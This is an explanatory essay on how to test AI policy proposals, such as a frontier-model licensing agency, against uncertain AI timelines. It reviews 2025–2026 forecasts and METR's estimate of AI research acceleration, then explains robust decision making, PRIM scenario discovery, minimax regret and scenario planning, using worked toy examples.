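# Testing AI policy proposals against short and long AI timelines

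## What is being tested, and what the forecasts now say

Testing an AI policy against timelines means asking whether the policy would still work if very capable AI came much sooner or much later than its authors expected. In AI forecasting, a *timeline* is the length of time until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Nearly every proposal for governing AI depends on a timeline, though often an unstated one.

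The value of an AI law can depend on when AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and nobody knows that date. Suppose Congress passes a law in December 2026 that sets up an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency needs three years to hire staff, write rules and build a testing laboratory, so it opens at the end of 2029. If AI systems take over most AI research in 2028, the agency opens after the transition that Congress wanted it to supervise. If they do so in 2033, the agency has had three years of practice and the slow start did little harm. If they do so in 2050, the agency has spent two decades licensing products under rules written for the models of the 2020s.

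### Arrival, takeoff and warning

People who talk about "short timelines" may have different endpoints in mind. Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the first system with a particular ability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. When judging a policy, it helps to distinguish the arrival date, the takeoff speed and how much warning outsiders get.

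A forecast of when AI will arrive means little unless it specifies a level of capability. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group whose numbers are used in much of the current debate, defines several levels. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The choice of milestone can affect the forecast date more than any evidence about progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field published in April by the research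 organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

*Takeoff speed* is how fast capabilities rise once AI does much of the work of AI research. Two people can disagree about it even if they agree on roughly when the process ends. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described, month by month, AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything cognitive) within 2027. Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was running at about 65% of that pace. After adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff, they calculated that the same takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median at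 the time had the takeoff starting later, in 2029, and lasting about one year. Both the calculated takeoff and Kokotajlo's would end around 2030, but a government would have two years to act in the first and about one in the second.

*Warning* is the time outsiders have between learning that a capability exists, or soon will, and feeling its effects. It depends heavily on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it before or without any public release. Someone who follows product launches sees only what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have chosen to release. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, where its central estimate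 was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, and required unusual access.

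A four-month delay is tolerable when models improve slowly. If AI shortens the time between model generations, more progress happens in those four months, so there is less warning even if companies disclose as promptly as before. There is even less warning if internal models pull further ahead of public ones, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists as a possible effect of automating research inside a leading company.

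The licensing agency's usefulness depends on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives, how quickly the rest of the transition follows, and how much warning there is. If the AI researcher arrives in 2028 but the rest of the transition takes ten years, an agency that opens at the end of 2029 can still supervise most of it. If it arrives in 2033 and capabilities then leap within weeks, the agency will already have its staff and laboratory, but it will be useless if each decision takes six months. With too little warning, the agency may not know which models to ask about.

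Four safeguards come up repeatedly in proposals for frontier AI. Notification rules require a developer to tell the government about a new system or a serious incident. Approval rules require it to get permission before using or releasing a system. Whistleblower protection shields employees from retaliation if they report a danger. Scrutiny by allied governments means testing, inspection, intelligence work or pressure that one government directs at an ally's AI developers or government.

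### The forecasts since 2025

The AI Futures Project publicly revises its forecasts several times a year and explains why, so its record shows how stable such forecasts are. They have moved in both directions. A note later added to *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before coding was fully automated.

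The forecasts then began to move earlier. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date moved partly because he now thought METR's "time horizon" was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

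The August revision was smaller, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, felt somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating the date agreed. Their preferred method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate and calculates when uplift will reach the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

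The forecast date is very sensitive to the inputs, even when the method stays the same. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which brings the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, and using that value with the original five-month doubling time pushes the date back to spring 2030.

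The group's overall forecasts also drew on revenue, time horizons and each author's own judgement, and they varied widely. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland explained in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he had deliberately set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in it and for data shortages. He had done the same with the group's previous model, and thought that events so far had supported this adjustment. The August model moved arrival slightly earlier but made takeoff slightly slower. It now allowed for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

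The forecasts changed abruptly in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every forecaster in the group now thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

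| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row concerns a harder milestone than the others, so the shift is larger than it looks from the dates alone. For that milestone, simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while the group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the latest evidence, gave a median of February 2027.

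Since August the group has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Newspaper summaries tend to omit this condition, which applies to all of these forecasts. A reader who wants to know when a superhuman AI researcher will actually appear also has to guess about politics. A policy that slows development would also push back the date people judge it against. The group itself argues for such a slowdown, and its scenario Plan A describes how one might go.

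### The METR estimate

The largest single cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

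The public part of the evidence is a composite score. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

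METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The attribution to AI is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share, the METR team was not unanimous about the overall rate, and METR never tried the unreleased models itself. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the central judgement largely on trust. METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

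Eighty per cent of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8), which Lifland and colleagues used as their estimate of the speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. A miss like that can mean that the world changed, the model was wrong, or METR's figure is too high. The group mostly blamed its model, but looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion.

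Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the rate of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms. If compute used to grow at rate *c* and the multipliers at rate *s*, capability grew at *c* + *s*. To double that rate with *c* unchanged, the multipliers have to grow at 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times their old rate. If compute used to contribute between half as much as algorithms and just as much, the multipliers have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which is Cotra's own rough estimate.

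Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, speeding up algorithmic progress by a given factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 for the acceleration, which makes the labour speed-up 4 to 9. She then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a personal speed-up of about 12. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people who feel twelve times faster may still be held up waiting for training runs.

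If Cotra is right, the estimate matters as much for predicting takeoff speed as for predicting arrival. Each better model would speed up work on its successor, and she writes that naively extrapolating these compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

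### The case against an acceleration

Independent measurements have been slower to show a change. IFP reported that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's had put its Mythos models on a higher trend line. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but linked it to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's two findings are consistent if progress sped up once, with those models, and has followed the new trend since.

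Newer data are starting to fit that reading less well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch index, higher than the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra predicted. One model above the trend is weak evidence, as Todd pointed out in the spring about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought Mythos might owe its jump to an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later work counts against that explanation for Anthropic's progress over the year as a whole. More testing may not settle the matter quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November study of public models, also found that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

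Others accept much of the measurement but doubt what follows from it. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were revising their views too fast (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). He observes that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, which may need data from fields where nobody has collected any. He also suspects that part of the acceleration came from more compute for experiments, as distinct from training. If so, AI doing research contributed less to the acceleration, and the loop that Cotra describes is weaker. IFP similarly worries that skills may not carry over from mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, to messier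 work. It adds that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan holds that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually through human institutions, as those of earlier technologies did. Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI now does at each level of automation. The AI Futures Project extrapolated from it that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in late 2027, but Narayanan sees no sign in it of an intelligence explosion. He cites software development, where many people expected a year ago that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, and they ship moderately faster. He expects the same in research, because people will still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He still sees room for regulation,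 and a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, seems to him a better target for it than thresholds of computing power.

The software precedent is a good reason not to infer progress from the share of tasks that AI performs. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which measures how fast the models themselves improve. METR's estimate does not weaken Tadepalli's first objection, under which a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and be followed by a slow takeoff. Neither camp pays much attention to that combination, but a policy should be able to handle it.

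### A three-year agency and a moving forecast

Sarma and colleagues found that estimates had moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power. They also found the field immature, with few resolved forecasts to check forecasters' records against and little independent validation of its influential models. Definitions explain part of the disagreement, but people with similar training, in the same organisations, still disagree when they look at the same data. Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts as military planners use contingencies, to pick out plausible, consequential and demanding futures, instead of looking for a single date to optimise around.

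The licensing agency, which opens at the end of 2029, shows why. Someone who designed it early in 2026 around Lifland's median for an Automated Coder would have had more than two years to spare. The agency's design did not change, but the margin fell to about six months by April and about one month by August. In November Lifland and his colleagues expected the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, about two years before the agency opens. The error can also run the other way. A government that had rushed an emergency regime into law in mid-2025 because of *AI 2027* would have seen the same group push its dates back by several years that December.

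Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. To cover the middle 80% of Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder, a policy would have to work for an arrival at any time from June 2027 to October 2070.

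## Comparing policies when nobody can agree on the odds

The standard way to choose between policies is to estimate how likely each future is, work out how well each policy would do in it, and recommend the policy with the best average result. This works for car insurance, where millions of past claims give reliable odds. But forecasters disagree about the odds for AI timelines, even within the AI Futures Project, and a policy that looks best under one forecast could do badly under another.

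In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out an alternative called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or how good or bad it would be. AI policy has all three problems. Researchers disagree about whether automating AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about dates. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will also see more harm in a year's delay than someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

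In robust decision making, the analyst reverses the usual order by starting with the proposed policies and looking for the conditions under which each would fail. Participants then discuss whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about, which is a narrower question than when AI will arrive. They are looking for a robust policy, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

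Lempert and colleagues use an 1893 survey to show why single forecasts are a poor foundation for policy. The American Press Association asked 74 commentators what life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, and another thought that rising productivity would cut the working day to three hours. Some of the 74 predicted fairly well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, adds that prediction from models fails when officials need it most, when they have many options and experts disagree about what the data mean. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions in such conditions can also undermine public trust.

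### Setting up the test

The analysis begins with four lists, which practitioners abbreviate as XLRM. For the three-year licensing agency described earlier, they might look like this:

| List | What goes in it | Entries for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous uncertainties (X) | Things the decision-makers cannot control | Arrival date, takeoff speed, warning |
| Policy levers (L) | Things they can do now | Opening date, legal powers, number of staff |
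| Relationships (R) | How the levers and uncertainties produce outcomes | How often refusing a licence prevents harm |
| Measures (M) | Standards for judging the outcomes | Disasters avoided, delay to useful products, cost |

A future combines one set of values for the uncertainties with one version of the relationships. A computer runs each policy through hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures and records its score on each measure. The measures should reflect what matters to everyone with a stake in the decision, so that a policy cannot pass merely because the analyst shares its sponsors' priorities.

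The software that generates the futures can be a simulation, a statistical model or just a look-up table. Nobody has to believe that it predicts anything. Lempert and colleagues want it to cover as wide a range of plausible futures as possible, and advise analysts to include a few that may be impossible rather than leave out one that matters. If a dubious future determines the result, analysts can examine it then and remove it if they find it implausible.

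Their own demonstration dealt with economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the rival camps. No fixed strategy proved robust. The researchers then tried strategies that set milestones, and searched for the future in which one of these did worst. Next they tried a strategy called Safety Valve, which depended on later events, and searched for its worst case too. Strategies that adjust to new information often do well in such tests because they don't have to be right from the start.

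### Finding where a policy fails

After a few thousand runs, the analyst has a table of successes and failures. *Scenario discovery* then reduces the failures to a short description of the conditions that produce them. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) illustrates this with invented data in which a policy fails when growth is above 0.5 and efficiency is below 0.4. Analysts call a set of conditions like this a box because it marks out a rectangle on a graph.

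For example, in a toy model, the licensing agency opens three years after Congress passes the law and needs six months for each decision. A superhuman AI researcher arrives *a* years after the law passes, and the takeoff from there to superintelligence lasts *d* years. The agency fails if the takeoff ends before its first decision (*a* + *d* < 3.5) or takes less time than one decision (*d* < 0.5). With *a* spread evenly from 0 to 20 years and *d* from 0 to 10, the agency fails in about 7% of futures. That figure depends on the ranges the modeller chose, so it is not the probability that the agency will fail.

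Analysts judge a box by three standards. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, *density* is the share of futures inside the box that are failures, and *interpretability* is how easy the box is to understand, which usually means how few conditions it has. The box "takeoff shorter than six months" has a density of 100% and a coverage of 69%. The other 31% of failures are early arrivals with somewhat slower takeoffs. A box with arrival within 3 years and a takeoff of 0.5 to 3.5 years captures all of them, but half the futures inside it are false alarms. Shrinking it to arrival within 1.5 years and a takeoff of 0.5 to 2 years removes the false alarms but misses half of those failures. Which of these two boxes is better depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm would do more damage.

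With two uncertainties, an analyst can see all this on graph paper. For larger problems, the usual tool is an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) explains it step by step. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. For each numerical factor, it considers cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of the range, and for each factor made up of categories, it considers dropping one category. In the simplest version, it makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because the slices are thin. It produces a series of ever smaller boxes, and the analyst chooses one by weighing coverage, density and interpretability.

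A well-known test case is an American proposal to get 25% of electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. To find out when it would become unacceptably expensive, Bryant and Lempert varied nine factors, including the cost of making biofuel and the supply of cheap biomass. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a software toolkit, runs PRIM on their data, which contain 882 runs, 89 of them failures. The first search ends in a box of 45 runs, all failures, so it captures just over half the failures with no false alarms. But the box restricts six of the nine factors, which is too many for most ministers to remember. The analyst can go back to an earlier, larger box and accept some false alarms in exchange for a simpler warning.

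The simplest version of PRIM tends to drop whole categories, because doing so can remove a large block of runs at once. In an illustration with 110 runs, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen show it discarding a category that held five of the 30 cases of interest. Dividing the improvement by the number of runs removed makes the algorithm trim a numerical factor instead. This weakness would matter for AI policy, because a model of it would probably have many categories, such as which country leads or whether a company releases its best model.

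The sides of PRIM's boxes also run parallel to the axes, while the toy agency's early failures lie below a sloping line, since a slower takeoff can make up for an earlier arrival. Rotating the axes first can help, but it makes the boxes harder to interpret. PRIM may also produce boxes that reflect noise rather than a real pattern. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) recommends testing every condition statistically and discarding any box with a condition that fails.

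The analyst uses the boxes to decide what to repair. In the toy model, cutting the time for each decision from six months to one reduces failures from about 7% of futures to 3%, while opening the agency a year sooner reduces them only to 6%. The analyst revises the policy, tests it again and looks for new failures. The cycle stops when the people involved can accept the remaining failures, or when every repair creates a worse problem elsewhere.

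### Three policies and three futures

A smaller example that can be worked by hand shows how to compare policies once they have scores. The scores are invented. In its three scenarios, transformative AI, meaning the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI, arrives in 1, 5 or 15 years. Policy A creates a licensing agency over three years and does nothing until it opens. Policy B requires developers to notify the government of new systems, starting now. Policy C starts notification now and also puts approval powers into law for the government to use if needed.

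| Policy | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: agency built over three years | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| B: light notification now | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| C: notification now, approval powers ready | 35 | 70 | 65 |

An analyst might produce C after stress-testing A and B. A fails if AI arrives before the agency opens, and B has no means of stopping anything. C is never the best policy in the table. It does slightly worse than B in the one-year future because drafting the extra powers takes up officials' time, and slightly worse than A in later ones because standby powers are weaker than an experienced agency.

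Write *u*(*x*, *s*) for the score of policy *x* in future *s*, and *p*(*s*) for the probability of that future. The *expected value* of a policy is its average score, weighted by probability:

EV(*x*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*), summed over all futures *s*.

If all three futures are equally likely, A averages 53.3, B 50 and C 56.7. An analyst who predicts and then acts would choose C without further analysis.

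*Regret* measures how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done:

Regret(*x*, *s*) = max *u*(*y*, *s*) − *u*(*x*, *s*), with the maximum taken over all policies *y* on the list.

The *minimax regret* rule, which Lempert and colleagues take from the statistician L. J. Savage, uses no probabilities and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

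| Policy | Regret, 1 year | Regret, 5 years | Regret, 15 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A and B could each turn out to be a bad mistake, while C is never more than 10 points below the best choice. *Relative regret* divides each regret by the best score in that future, on the view that losing 30 points matters more when only 40 were available. This gives 75% for A, 37.5% for B and 12.5% for C, which separates A from B and again puts C first.

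*Satisficing*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a policy that is good enough. The analyst sets a pass mark *t* and prefers the policy that reaches it in the largest share of futures:

Pass rate(*x*) = (number of futures with *u*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *t*) ÷ (number of futures).

With a pass mark of 35, B and C pass in all three futures and A in two.

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but an analyst can also work out which probabilities would change the decision. If we leave out the 15-year future and let *p* be the probability of the one-year future, the expected values are 80 − 70*p* for A, 50 − 10*p* for B and 70 − 35*p* for C. C beats A when *p* is above 10/35, or about 0.29, and beats B when *p* is below 20/25, or 0.80. On these scores, someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within a year at 30% and someone who puts it at 75% should both choose C.

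That range includes all of the AI Futures Project's November estimates of the chance of AI at this level before 2028, which run from 35 to 65%. On these scores, its forecasters could therefore all support C without settling their differences. A still scores better for someone who thinks the chance is 5%. The range also depends on when transformative AI would arrive if it doesn't arrive early. If it will come in either one year or 15, C is best for *p* between about 0.17 and 0.50.

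### Where the method can mislead

Regret compares each policy with the best one on the list, so adding a policy can change how the others rank. Suppose someone proposes D, an emergency halt to frontier training, and gives it invented scores of 90, 20 and 10. D works very well if transformative AI is a year away and is a damaging false alarm otherwise. The best score in the one-year future is now 90, which raises B's largest regret to 50 and C's to 55. A's is 80 and D's is 60. The minimax regret rule now selects B instead of C, even though it rejects D and nothing about B or C has changed.

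This is a serious defect in a rule for legislatures, where a lobbyist can always propose another amendment. Expected value does not have it, because a new option cannot change the averages of the old ones. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge other faults in Savage's rule. It gives no extra weight to a view that many people hold, it can be too sensitive to improbable disasters, and participants can manipulate the result by misstating the weights they give to different futures. They therefore use regret to search for weaknesses and leave the final choice to people, who can see the futures in which each policy does badly. This is a good answer as long as those people look at the whole table and not just the winner. A legislature that compared B and C future by future would see that B does 5 points better than C if AI comes within a year and 20 points worse if it takes five, whether or not D is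 an option.

Adding D also narrows the agreement on C. If we consider only the one-year and five-year futures, D has the highest expected value when *p* is above about 0.48. This threshold is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, so its forecasters would no longer all favour the same policy. Agreement between people with different timelines therefore depends partly on which policies people have thought of.

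The choice of futures matters just as much. If the one-year future is removed from the example, A is best in both remaining futures and has no regret. The toy agency's results also depend on the choice of futures, though less obviously. When arrival dates were spread over 20 years, faster decisions helped more than an earlier opening. When the dates are spread over only five years, an earlier opening helps more. Opening a year sooner reduces failures from 14% of futures to 9.0%, while faster decisions reduce them to 9.8%. An analyst who counts failures across an evenly spaced set of futures has in effect assigned probabilities to them, perhaps without noticing.

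Lempert and colleagues think the greatest danger to their method is using too narrow a set of futures, and they advise adding any plausible future in which some policy on the list would do badly. A future in which all the policies score the same can be left out, because it adds no regret to any of them. This advice is sound but hard to follow in a bureaucracy. Popper describes how the Pentagon's military services negotiated an official set of planning scenarios. Nobody then wanted to reopen it, for fear that new conditions might seem to count against one service's policies and programmes and start a quarrel. He also warns that as models grow, fewer people understand them, and people lose track of the assumptions made to keep the computation manageable. If several AI think tanks adopted the same model, they would also all miss whatever it leaves out.

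Even when the policies, futures and scores are fixed, different measures of robustness can favour different policies. In the original three-policy example, C is best by minimax regret. With a pass mark of 40, B is best because it is the only policy that passes in every future. With a pass mark of 70, A is best because it passes in two futures, while C passes in one and B in none. These measures reflect different attitudes to failure. Somebody who thinks any score below 40 means catastrophe has good reason to prefer B, and no formula can prove them wrong. Lempert and colleagues concede that robustness suits people who worry a good deal about losses, and that an entrepreneur or a discontented state may care more about the few futures with huge gains. An honest analyst reports the result under several measures and explains whose concerns each represents.

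A more basic objection is that decision-makers should use their best probabilities. Forecasts are uncertain, but a rule that ignores them discards the evidence they contain. A minister who puts the chance of the one-year future at 10% and the five-year future at 90% expects 73 points from A and 66.5 from C. Choosing C to please colleagues with shorter timelines would give up 6.5 expected points by the minister's own estimate. Declining to state a probability does not avoid the problem, since choosing either A or C still amounts to favouring one range of probabilities over another.

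This objection has good replies, though they do not remove it entirely. Lempert and colleagues accept some use of probabilities, but find subjective ones a poor way to represent knowledge when many uncertainties depend on one another. They find them more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain. Even then they would ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision, as in the calculation for C. Popper gives an organisational reason for caution. People at the bottom of a hierarchy know how shaky their information is, but their doubts disappear as summaries pass upwards. A minister who receives the figure "10%" may not know how much the analysts disagreed about it.

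Maximum regret also limits how much anyone can expect to lose by compromising. Whatever probabilities a person holds, the expected loss from choosing C over the best policy on the list cannot exceed C's average regret under those probabilities. That average cannot exceed C's largest regret, which is 10 points. The corresponding limit for A and B is 30. Someone with very confident views can therefore accept C as a compromise, knowing the most they can expect to lose. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the scores and covers only the policies and futures in the table.

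In practice, a government can use both approaches. If it trusts its forecasts, it should use them to calculate expected values, then check how wrong the forecasts would have to be to overturn the result. In the past year, the best-known forecasters moved their dates by years, so that check deserves more weight than the expected values.

### Attempts to use these methods for AI

Very little of this work exists for AI. Nobody appears to have published a complete robust decision analysis of an AI law, in which analysts use a model to generate many futures, identify the conditions under which the law fails, then revise the law and test it again. Analysts have used the method in other fields. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites several works on it, including a 2025 study in which Mangin and colleagues used robust decision making to evaluate British state support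 for nuclear programmes.

Most writing on AI that draws on these ideas is qualitative. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) starts from deep uncertainty and recommends that governments have the resources to act early and scale up their action, that rules respond quickly to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds allow for the behaviour of complex systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come closer to a robust policy. They want the United States to prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They distinguish this from both winning the race and slowing it down. These recommendations are plausible, but without scores or a set of futures to test them against, a reader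 cannot find out where they would fail.

Some people have built simulations of related problems. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses game theory because there were too few data on AI races. In its model, developers can move faster by cutting corners on safety, but those who do may suffer a disaster and lose their gains. The paper explores when to expect safe or unsafe behaviour and how regulation might affect it. A robust decision analysis could use this model as one version of the relationships between policy and outcome. Because it models how competitors behave in a race, it would have to be extended considerably before it could compare an agency that opens in 2029 with a notification rule that starts tomorrow.

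The closest working simulation, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), compares rules for deciding how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. It tests each rule using the same information and simulated events, with AI that is reliable, noisy, improving or degraded. An adaptive rule reduced the AI's authority when its behaviour deteriorated and could restore it when the evidence improved. Robust decision making requires testing rival rules on identical futures, as this simulation does. But the adaptive rule depends on updating probabilities, a step that people with different timelines cannot agree on, and the simulation covers decisions inside one organisation, not legislation.

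*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most neglected tools in AI governance and proposes treating policies as hypotheses to test before deployment. Jonas, Echo and colleagues announced in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* that they were developing a simulation sandbox for anticipating future policy.

The relationships are much harder to supply than the software, since PRIM and the tools for running thousands of futures are already available. An analyst can easily vary the arrival date from one year to forty, but has little evidence about how often a notification would lead an official to act, or how much harm a refused licence would prevent. A large model built on guesses about those links could look far more authoritative than the three-policy table, even though its numbers would be just as invented. Analysts could start with the parts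 they can check against experience, such as how long agencies take to open and to reach decisions. For the rest, they would have to set out, event by event, how they think a policy would take effect.

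## Testing a policy by writing out what would happen

The simplest way to show how a policy would take effect is to write out, event by event, what would happen after a government adopted it. Planners at the oil company Shell, led by Pierre Wack, made such stories respectable in business in the early 1970s. They described several futures for the oil market, including one in which the producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. When this happened in late 1973, Shell's managers had already discussed how they would respond. In this technique, called *scenario planning*, planners start with several futures and ask how an organisation would cope with each. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to AI and describes five futures.

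The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) describes a related method that starts with a single proposal. The proposal's supporters try to write a plausible future in which it makes the world better. After each event, they ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. People do not always act in their own interests, but if the story relies on someone passing up an obvious advantage, the supporters have to explain why.

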